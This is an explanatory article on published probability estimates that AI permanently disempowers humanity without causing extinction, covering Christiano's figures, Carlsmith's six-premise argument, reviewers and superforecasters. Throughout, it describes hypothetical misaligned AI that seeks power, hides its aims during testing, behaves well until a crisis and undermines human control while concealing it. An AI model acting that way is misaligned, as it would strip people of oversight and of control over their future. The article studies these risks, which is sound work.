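# Estimates of permanent human disempowerment by AI without human extinction

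## What the estimates measure: takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Permanent human disempowerment is a hypothetical outcome in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future and has no realistic way to regain it. People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually discuss it together with human extinction, and many of them give a single probability for the two, although the outcomes differ. AI systems that came to run the world's governments, armies and industries might kill everyone, or they might leave billions of people alive, perhaps comfortably, with no say in anything important.

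Many published figures are estimates of related outcomes, such as an AI takeover, human extinction, or extinction and disempowerment combined, rather than of the chance that humans permanently lose power but survive. Deriving that chance from them requires careful attention to definitions and a little arithmetic. Nearly all of the figures are personal judgements, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

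### Four futures

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems that do not share human values come to hold effectively all power, by force or by other means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales sets out the usual case for taking this possibility seriously. Money, computing power and control of technology help with almost any goal, so AI systems that pursue goals may seek them, and systems that are numerous, capable and already at work in armies and economies might succeed. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, but thinks it is worth asking what would follow if it did.

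An AI takeover could lead to human extinction. Many of the people who now make major decisions care whether humanity survives, and a takeover would remove that safeguard.

A takeover could also leave people alive but powerless. The AIs in control might care about humans a little, or lose little by leaving them a small share of the world's resources.

Humans could lose control without a takeover or any plotting by AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

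Finally, AI might cause mass death while humans still hold power. For instance, a terrorist group could use it to design a biological weapon, with the AI working as its users intended. Takeover estimates exclude this outcome, and extinction estimates include it only if nobody survives.

The boundaries between these futures are blurry. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy to flourish and might become unable to pay for them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, so even a takeover that killed nine people in ten would not count. "Non-extinction" therefore covers outcomes ranging from people living prosperously without work to a few survivors in hiding.

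### What "permanent" and "disempowerment" require

In their failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki trace how AI-related harm could spread and which barriers would have to fail, but they don't put a probability on the result. They count surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and permanently lack realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI, delegating decisions for a while or losing control temporarily is not enough.

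According to Sienicki and Sienicki, to keep meaningful influence people must be able in practice, through suitable institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not have to supervise every machine. A country whose ministers follow AI advice on everything still has its power if it could drop the system next year and manage without it. If nobody could run the country without the system, or ever learn to, the ministers' legal right to switch it off would give them very little power.

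Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. AI systems might *dominate* people by exercising illegitimate power over them. They might *incapacitate* people by undermining their ability to get food and shelter or to build a worthwhile life. Or they might *disenfranchise* humanity, leaving humans without influence over the shape of civilisation. Most discussion of takeover centres on disenfranchisement, which is defined in a way that allows disenfranchised people to live pleasantly. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for the economy. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs.

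Estimates also differ in whose loss of power they count. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another group has lost control. A human dictator with an AI-run police force would disempower almost everybody, but humanity as a whole would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be in control. Some estimates of existential catastrophe include this kind of dictatorship, but estimates of AI takeover do not.

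"Permanent" is harder to define, because a literal reading would exclude nearly every case, since some chance of recovery nearly always remains. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship so well equipped that it will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Greaves argues that the dictatorship still counts as an existential catastrophe because that chance is so small. The word "realistic" in Sienicki and Sienicki's definition also allows for such cases.

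Greaves also points out that nobody living just after such a takeover could be certain that it was permanent. Respondents who are asked for the probability of permanent disempowerment by 2100 are therefore in effect estimating whether a point of no return will have passed by then, and no one will be able to check the answer with certainty in 2100. The deadline also means that if humanity passed the point of no return in 2060 and died out in 2150, the outcome would count as disempowerment without extinction.

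"Loss of control", a phrase that now appears in legislation and company policies, is not a safe substitute for "disempowerment". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. The loss need not be irreversible under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whereas the International AI Safety Report defines it as having no clear path to regaining control. The playbook puts extinction at the upper end of its own scale and sets human disempowerment aside because of its "uncertain nature".

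### Why many writers count survival without power as a catastrophe

Permanent disempowerment is usually classed with extinction because both destroy humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki note that in 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped the permanent and drastic curtailment of that potential with humanity's annihilation. The philosopher Toby Ord later gave a similar but shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, explains that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. This could happen through extinction, or through a civilisation surviving intact in a terrible form it can never leave. Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to gradual disempowerment, arguing that even if living standards never fell, people would have lost the ability to direct resources towards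 their own ends, and with it an enormous amount of humanity's potential.

Ord stipulates, in a passage included in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, that the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone, with very little left, so a modest loss of influence would not qualify as an existential catastrophe.

Some people still object to classifying permanent disempowerment as existential, for largely unrelated reasons. One is that "existential" suggests a threat to existence, and in these futures people go on existing. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint but keeps the term for continuity. Another is that the size of the loss depends on the baseline. For example, AI systems might take the rest of the reachable universe and leave humanity the Solar System, where everyone lives well. The loss could be nearly total compared with what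 humans might have done with all those stars, but it is hard to see a disaster compared with life today.

How bad a takeover would be may also depend on who takes over, and from whom. Greaves notes that the replacement of humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors share the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Bales leaves open whether some disempowerment might even be desirable, and observes that a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI (AI whose aims fit human interests) could turn out very well, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. It also disputes the paper's forecast,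 arguing that without misaligned AI, a small group of people ending up with most of the power seems more likely than everyone losing it.

The dispute over aligned AI is partly about the definition. If people could take their authority back, Sienicki and Sienicki's second condition would not be met, so nobody would be permanently disempowered. If they could not take it back but were glad of the result, the definition would apply, though "catastrophe" seems the wrong word. Two people who agree on the chance of every future described above can therefore still report different risks of catastrophe, and pollsters have asked directly whether disempowerment counts as doom.

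### Finding the survivors' share by subtraction

A *pooled question* asks for one probability that covers both outcomes, as the AI Impacts survey of researchers does when it asks about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. If the same person also gives a probability for extinction alone, subtraction leaves the part in which humans survive:

P(non-extinction disempowerment) = P(disempowerment or extinction) − P(extinction)

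This works because the pooled event includes every future that ends in extinction. If someone answers 25% to the pooled question and 10% to the extinction question, the remaining 15% is their probability that people survive but are disempowered. The *non-extinction share* of their estimate is 15/25, or 60%.

The first term in the subtraction has to be the pooled probability, which includes extinction. A figure for "disempowerment" may or may not include it, because extinction also ends human influence. Bales remarks that extinction would plausibly bring disenfranchisement with it. Sienicki and Sienicki let permanent loss of agency overlap with extinction and treat the disempowerment of survivors as its distinct non-extinction form. If an estimate of disempowerment already excludes extinction, subtracting the probability of extinction would remove it twice.

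The two terms also have to match in every other respect. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or endpoint criteria cannot be combined directly. Subtracting a ten-year extinction estimate from a pooled estimate for the whole century leaves a remainder that includes any extinction after the first ten years. Subtracting an all-cause extinction estimate from a pooled estimate for AI alone makes the remainder too small. If the pooled estimate covers existential catastrophe in general, the remainder also includes outcomes such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which need not involve AI systems holding power.

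Groups of respondents bring another difficulty. Survey reports often give the median, the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and medians do not subtract. Here are three invented respondents:

| Respondent | Pooled answer | Extinction answer | Difference | Non-extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9% | 1 point | 10% |
| B | 25% | 5% | 20 points | 80% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 17% |
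| Median | 25% | 9% | 10 points | 17% |

The medians of the two questions differ by 16 points, but the 25% is B's answer and the 9% is A's, so the 16-point gap is not any respondent's view. The median of the individual differences is 10 points. The error is much larger for the share of the risk that falls on futures with survivors. Dividing 16 by 25 gives a share of 64%, while the middle respondent puts it at about 17%.

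Means can be subtracted more reliably than medians. The mean pooled answer is 31.7% and the mean extinction answer is 21.3%, and the gap of 10.3 points (before rounding) equals the mean of the individual differences. However, a few very high answers can pull a mean upwards. The sound procedure is to subtract each respondent's extinction answer from their pooled answer first and summarise afterwards, which requires individual answers from people who saw both questions. With medians alone, and assuming that the same people answered both questions consistently, we know only that the gap lies between the smallest and largest individual differences, which are 1 and 20 points for A, B and C.

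### The several meanings of p(doom)

The press calls most of these numbers p(doom), short for the probability of doom. The term became widely known in September 2026, when a resignation post by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* warned that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article then listed figures without sorting them by meaning: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called such numbers a wild guess.

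A second article, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reported two kinds of estimate. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Subtracting 10 from 25 gives 15 points, as in the worked example above, but the result is meaningless here because the figures come from two people and describe different events, only one of which has a stated deadline. The article also quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, and who distinguished loss of control from death. Christiano expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it without more robust alignment, and added, "If that happens then most people could die."

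## Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates: 22% takeover, 11% takeover with most people dead

In April 2023, Christiano estimated the risk of people losing control to AI separately from the risk of people dying. He was then running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests. People had misread some figures he gave on a podcast that month, so he wrote a short forum post with his best guess for each version of the question. Subtracting one of these figures from another is safer than doing so with figures from different people, because he produced them all at once and showed how they add up.

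### The numbers and how they add up

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He noted that a takeover need not kill anyone and might not even be an objectively terrible future. Of the 22 percentage points, 15 are for takeover by AI systems that humans build, including any takeover that happens before AI has made human mental work obsolete. The other 7 are for cases in which human-built AI does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows later.

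Christiano put a 20% probability on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that could make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those percentage points, and the other 9 cover deaths without a takeover, for example from a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of AI or during the rapid change that follows it. He would not describe all of these deaths as coming "from AI", but he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting.

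The largest figure, 46%, is Christiano's probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI. It combines 22 points for takeover, 9 for deaths without a takeover, and 15 for other failures during accelerated technological change. His examples of other failures were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Some of these could resemble the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

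The categories in the post overlap. Separated out, they look like this:

| Future | Probability | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, most people die within ten years | 11% | Stated |
| AI takeover, most people do not die within ten years | 11% | 22 − 11 |
| No takeover, most people die within ten years | 9% | Stated |
| Future irreversibly damaged in some other way | 15% | Stated |
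| None of these | 54% | 100 − 46 |

On these numbers, half of the takeover probability is for futures in which most people survive at least the first decade. Of the 46 percentage points for an irreversibly damaged future, 26 (about 57%) are for futures in which most people survive that decade, with 11 from takeover and 15 from other failures.

Of those 26 points, the 11 from takeover are clearly disempowerment without extinction. The other 15 may not all be, since a permanent dystopia might have a human dictator, and people who bind themselves to a foolish commitment may still run the world afterwards. Christiano did not divide the 15 points, so his figure for survivors without power is between 11% and 26%, before any allowance for what he meant by "most humans".

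### Deaths that the categories miss

A reader asked whether "dying" meant literally everyone. Christiano replied that he had meant the probability that more than half of all humans die, and that this was fairly close to his estimate of the expected fraction killed. That threshold is far short of extinction, since a takeover that killed 60% of people would meet it and still leave more than three billion alive. A takeover that killed 40% would fall in the table's second row, which covers takeovers that most people survive.

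Christiano's 11% for takeover with most people dead is an upper limit on extinction through takeover within the ten-year window, because it includes futures where a minority survives under AI rule. He did not estimate how much of the 11% those futures account for. If all the relevant deaths fall within the window, at least half of his 22% takeover estimate is for futures without extinction.

Christiano defined the 9% for deaths without a takeover as the probability that most humans die, but a few lines later, when he added it into the 46%, he called it extinction probability. He later conceded that this was imprecise. He had assumed the two probabilities were very similar, which he thought was roughly true but was not sure about. The difference matters because survivors of a terrible war might rebuild, and humanity's future would then not be irreversibly damaged. If, for example, only 5 of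 the 9 points involved irreversible damage, the total would fall from 46% to 42%, and the 26 points without mass death would make up 62% of it.

Another commenter objected to the ten-year limit, because the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% for takeover has no explicit deadline. If AI systems took over and most people died in year fifteen, subtracting 11% from 22% would count those people as survivors. In the commenter's example, a further 3% chance of such late deaths would raise the share of takeovers that kill most people from 50% to 64% (14 out of 22). Since Christiano gave no figure for late deaths, the commenter thought the ratio could not be determined exactly but was higher than one half.

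Asked about the deadline, Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views were not precise enough to distinguish takeovers in that period from later ones. His answer addresses late takeovers but only partly addresses late deaths, because AI systems could seize power in year eight and most people could die in year twelve. It still makes one half a reasonable reading of how likely he thought it was that most people would die if AI took over. It is little evidence of whether the survivors' descendants would still be alive a century later.

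### How much weight the numbers can bear

Christiano asked readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. With that much variation, the gap between 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death is not meaningful, and the implied one-half chance that a takeover leaves most people dead could easily have been a third or two-thirds.

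Christiano said that only his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built AI was related to his day job. He didn't recommend deferring even to that number, and "definitely" not to the others, which include all his estimates of how many people would die. In the comments he said that he had not thought deeply about whether people would survive a takeover, since a world run by AI that cares little about humans seemed bad in expectation either way. He thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone literally dying was 10%, 50% or 90%, but not much to his choice of what to work on. His main reason for expecting survivors was that AI systems might care about humans a small amount, an argument that Ryan Greenblatt later used in estimating deaths after a takeover.

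Christiano's estimates are rough guesses, and he gave less thought to the split between takeover and death than to the rest. He thought the percentages added little to his general view that the world is reasonably robust against extinction but much less robust against takeover and other failures, where no outside force puts events back on course.

Christiano's estimates take into account people's efforts to prevent disaster. Without any such efforts, he put the chance of takeover at about 50%. He first compared this with his overall 22%, then corrected the comparison to 15% because the 50% covered only AI systems built by humans. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, perhaps 80% to 90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario, because government policy is hard to separate from the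 precautions any firm would take to make a good product. He did not estimate deaths in this scenario, so his figures can't be used to tell whether prevention mainly avoids takeovers that people would survive or takeovers that would kill them.

### Another estimate from the discussion

One respondent gave different estimates and, unusually, explained the reasoning behind them. The respondent assigned 33% to outcomes that fit none of the categories, and a tenth of what was left to catastrophic misuse, such as AI-designed weapons. In the remaining cases, the respondent gave a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AI became able to take over the world. The result is 24% for takeover (0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4) and about 7% for misuse, which together make 31% for doom, and 36% for things turning out fine.

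The respondent then added that in about half of the takeover scenarios many humans would live "pretty reasonable lives". Removing 12 points from 31 leaves 19, and the respondent put the chance of everyone dying at 15% to 20%. This is close to Christiano's split, with half of a takeover probability in the low twenties going to scenarios with survivors, but Christiano's half requires only that most people are alive within the window, and they could be miserable.

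The respondent took the agreement as a sign of how uninformative explicit probabilities are in this area. That seems more reasonable than treating it as confirmation, since both people were working from intuition and one had just read the other's figures. They disagreed most clearly about catastrophes without a takeover. The respondent thought the world so robust that it would take active effort to derail it, while Christiano gave such catastrophes a 24% chance, more than the 22% he gave takeover.

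### The podcast remark and the headlines

Christiano's post was meant to clarify figures he had given on the podcast Bankless, in the episode *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (Adams and Hoffman, 2023). In a segment labelled "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI", he guessed at a 10% to 20% chance of AI takeover with "many, most humans dead", and said that the overall chance of doom might be more like 50-50 shortly after AI reached human level.

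The confusion started with Christiano rather than the journalists, because his own sentence joined takeover and death. In the post, he puts the probability of takeover at 22% and of takeover with most people dead at 11%. The range of 10% to 20% he gave when speaking roughly fits either. He later said in another discussion that 10% to 20% was his guess at the chance of humans irreversibly losing control of AI systems, which suggests he had meant takeover, whether or not people died.

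Press coverage favored the deadlier reading. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, applied the whole 10% to 20% range to a takeover with many or most humans dead. The article came out on 3 May, after the clarifying post, but did not mention the post's separate figures. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of the range and called the event an apocalypse. That 20% is nearly twice the 11% that Christiano gave to takeover with mass death. Hoffman's preview for the podcast itself, *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, was vaguer, describing the 10% to 20% as the chance of misalignment leading to a catastrophic outcome for the human race, which could include outcomes with survivors.

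Christiano's 50-50 remark matches his 46% estimate for an irreversibly damaged future. More than half of that 46% involves no mass death, but a widely shared tweet presented the remark as the probability of AI killing everyone. Christiano said this was "not really right". He suspected that people who use the term p(doom) assume that nearly all existential risk from AI comes from losing control, and that losing control necessarily means extinction. He thought both assumptions were hard to defend. One commenter on the post, whose own figure for irreversible damage was 80% to 90%, had believed Christiano's was closer to 20% than 50%.

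### Newer figures from September 2026

Christiano has since published new estimates, but they don't separate takeover from death. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. As in 2023, he described the figures as subjective beliefs not based on a precise model.

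Christiano was concerned that AI could soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might fully automate this research within 18 months, and he thought it could take several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve their own successors, and within six months might make more algorithmic progress than the field had made in almost a decade. He expected this to produce superintelligent systems. Developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, and he worried that this training might motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done.

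The new 15% equals the old figure for takeover by AI that humans build, but the two cover different periods. The 2023 estimate had no calendar deadline, and nearly all of its takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI arriving. The 2026 estimate covers only the period up to September 2029, and if powerful AI might take longer than that, more risk would come afterwards. Christiano's total could now be higher than 22%, and it is unlikely to be much lower unless he thinks most of the danger will have passed by September 2029.

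The warning that Axios quoted, that most people could die if humanity lost control, includes no probability. Applying the 2023 ratio of one-half would give a 7% or 8% chance of a loss of control that most people survive. But this combines a rough ratio from one year with a total from another, and Christiano has not said that he still believes the ratio. The 11% estimate for takeover with most people dead is best cited as his view in April 2023.

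News coverage again grouped loss of control with extinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) put Christiano's statement alongside Hinton's remark that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Christiano, however, had estimated the chance of losing control and said only that most people could die as a result.

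## Joe Carlsmith's report: disempowerment as a step in a six-premise argument

Christiano gave a best guess for each outcome. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead broke one route to catastrophe into six steps, put a probability on each and multiplied them. One step is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, so he estimated disempowerment by AI but did not estimate extinction separately.

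Carlsmith released his report in April 2021 with an overall estimate of about 5%. The later version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), keeps that calculation and adds a note raising the estimate to more than 10%.

### The six premises and their product

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, though they may be worse than people at many other things. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world that represent fairly accurately what power over people would let them do.

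Carlsmith counts such a system as misaligned for practical purposes if it would seek power in unintended ways under the conditions it actually meets after release, so a dangerous tendency that nothing triggers does not matter to the argument. All six premises have a deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
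| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways, doing, say, over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
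| Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith states only the final product, rounded to 5%. The 5.4% for disempowerment comes from multiplying his first five probabilities. He would add a percentage point or two to the total for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit every premise.

Multiplying the probabilities works because each one is conditional on the premises before it. The 40% for disempowerment is the chance that humanity loses power once misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. It does not measure how likely the whole sequence is.

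### Why Carlsmith chose these numbers

The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own. Someone who is certain that APS systems will exist by 2070 but keeps his other numbers would get 8.3% for disempowerment and 7.9% for catastrophe. He assigns 80% to the incentives premise because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks, though collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same tasks.

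He is less sure how hard alignment will be. He thinks a system that would never seek power under any conditions looks very hard to build, but developers may only need one that behaves well in the conditions it will meet, and he expects testing to catch many bad systems before release. But a system might hide its aims during testing, or a company under competitive pressure might knowingly take the risk. If alignment proves hard, he thinks the less responsible developers will deploy misaligned systems and push others to follow, which explains the 65% for high-impact failures. His remaining 35% rests mainly on the hope that earlier, smaller failures would alert people in time, the possible limits to what the misaligned systems could do, and everyone's strong incentives to avoid such damaging mistakes.

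The step from expensive failures to disempowerment is large. Carlsmith doesn't think it's certain that AI systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, could take over the world. They would need computing power, money and control of factories or human workers, while people with their own AI tools tried to stop them. Serious incidents might also lead to recalls, new laws and international bans. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries, and that people have largely avoided human cloning.

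These corrections could fail if AI capabilities improved too fast for people to learn from each failure. They could also fail slowly if safe systems cost more or did less than risky ones, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release, until a crisis made seizing power worth the risk. Carlsmith thinks that a world that had suffered this much damage would be in a dire position but might still manage to correct the problem, and he settles on 40%.

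### What the 5.4% includes

Carlsmith's disempowerment premise could hold even if no single AI ruled the world. Many systems could compete and cooperate with one another while people had no part in it. He compares this to chimpanzees today, who are powerless relative to humans although no single human is in charge.

The premise also does not require anyone to die. Carlsmith describes destruction, coercion and extinction as one route to disempowering humans, possibly through engineered diseases, weaponised drones or attacks on food and water supplies. But he says that AI systems could also gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Developers might even train a system not to harm people directly but still leave it inclined to take power in other ways.

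The 5.4% therefore covers disempowerment both with and without extinction, and Carlsmith gives no extinction figure to subtract from it. His numbers are consistent with humans surviving in nearly all of those cases or in almost none.

Carlsmith's estimate also excludes some routes to disempowerment, including cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong humans and cases where misaligned AI causes catastrophe without seeking power. Much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would fall outside the premises, because firms and governments could hand over control without any AI system trying to get it. Carlsmith also considers people sharing power with misaligned systems they cannot remove. This would not count as full disempowerment, though he doubts it would be stable.

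### Why 95% for the catastrophe premise, and how to lower it

Carlsmith says he hasn't thought much about the final premise. Loosely following Ord, he treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Under this definition, the premise is true if a future steered by misaligned AI would be worth far less than the futures people could otherwise have reached.

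Someone who believes that sufficiently intelligent systems end up with similar, good objectives could assign a probability lower than 95%. Carlsmith rejects the simplest version of this view, in which intelligence leads a system to discover what is right and then to want it. If people program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not make it realize that it should win or reduce poverty instead. He finds it harder to assess the idea that advanced systems might cooperate for strategic reasons. But intelligent, strategic humans have committed many atrocities, and he thinks it unwise to rely on AI systems being nice to much weaker people.

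A reader might also believe that the AI systems in control would be conscious and happy, that satisfying their preferences would be valuable, or that they would share some human values. Carlsmith lists these possibilities without pursuing them.

Under Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe, the chance that AI might treat people well is a weaker reason to doubt that disempowerment would be one. People living well in a small corner of the universe would still have lost most of their potential, unless the AI systems did something worthwhile with the rest of the universe. Good treatment matters far more to a reader who judges the outcome by how well people live.

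Carlsmith objects to humans losing power to AI by accident, before they understand what they are giving up. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. He thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration and perhaps political rights, and that sharing power with them may ultimately be the right choice.

He also lets readers substitute their own definition of an existential catastrophe. If a reader substituted extinction, the final premise would become the chance that everyone dies if humanity is disempowered. As an illustration, a 50% chance would split the 5.4% into 2.7% for extinction and 2.7% for survival without power, while a 10% chance would give 0.5% and 4.9%. The report doesn't estimate this chance, but Greenblatt later tried to estimate something close to it.

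### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft and put their own probabilities on the premises. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it acknowledged that the claims were imprecise and asked only for a loose sense of how likely each one seemed. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve reviews, two of which he added in later years. Ten reviewers gave enough numbers to calculate their probability of disempowerment:

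| Reviewer | Disempowerment premise | Catastrophe premise | Product of first five premises | Stated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 95% | 32% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 13% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 70% | 3.2% | 2% |
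| David Wallace | 75% | No answer | 1.7% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares merged several premises and put the probability of catastrophe above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001%, but may have misread the final premise.

The reviewers disagreed far more about whether AI would permanently disempower humanity than about whether that would be a catastrophe. Thorstad, the most sceptical of the ten, and Kokotajlo, the most worried, both gave the catastrophe premise 98%. They may still have expected different outcomes for people, because a reviewer could give that premise 98% while expecting everybody to survive.

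Aschenbrenner's 50% was the lowest of the usable answers. He thought any systems people failed to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones. Tarsney found it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans ought to have given the AI systems power but had refused.

On the disempowerment premise, Aschenbrenner expected failures to be fairly easy to correct, with help from cybersecurity, controls on computing power and other AI systems. Soares thought only a narrow range of AI capability would allow a failure to be both dramatic and correctable. If so, the trillion-dollar failure Carlsmith imagines might come too late to serve as a warning.

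In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also questioned the grounds for expecting AI to seek power at all, disputing whether mathematical theorems about power-seeking agents support the conclusion of Carlsmith's argument.

### The superforecasters' lower estimates

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. They first answered alone, then debated their answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported the medians after a final round in May 2023:

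| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build these systems and have trouble aligning them, but they were much more confident than he was that the world would contain the damage. Their 5% for disempowerment is one-eighth of his figure and lowers the product more than any other premise.

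When the superforecasters estimated the whole argument directly, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their separate medians. It was also higher than the 0.5% that those medians imply for disempowerment, although this kind of catastrophe cannot happen without disempowerment. Individual superforecasters need not have contradicted themselves, because multiplying medians from separate questions doesn't reliably give the median for the whole argument. Dividing the 1% by their 40% for the catastrophe premise gives a disempowerment probability of 2.5%. Their answers therefore suggest a probability between 0.5% and 2.5%, depending on the method, but neither figure is anyone's stated view.

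The forecasters' 40% for the catastrophe premise implies a 60% chance that permanent disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe. It does not mean they expected humans to survive 60% of the time. A forecaster might have answered 40% because people could live well under AI, or because AI successors could be valuable in their own right. Carlsmith regarded this premise as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

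Carlsmith lowered his estimates only somewhat in response to the project. The written arguments had not changed his views much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think AI risk is lower than he does. Still, he accepted that low estimates from superforecasters should make him less worried if high estimates would have made him more worried.

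The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070. They gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Together these imply a 2.4% risk. The longer deadline could explain part of the difference from their 1% estimate, but the questions also described different systems, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

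### Does multiplying premises make the risk look too small?

Kokotajlo and Soares worried about what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product too much. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gave the example of a cautious reader who assigns 99% to each of ten practically certain premises, which lowers the product to about 90%. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. In a world where misaligned AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage, the chance of worse to come might be much higher than it seems to someone estimating it in 2021.

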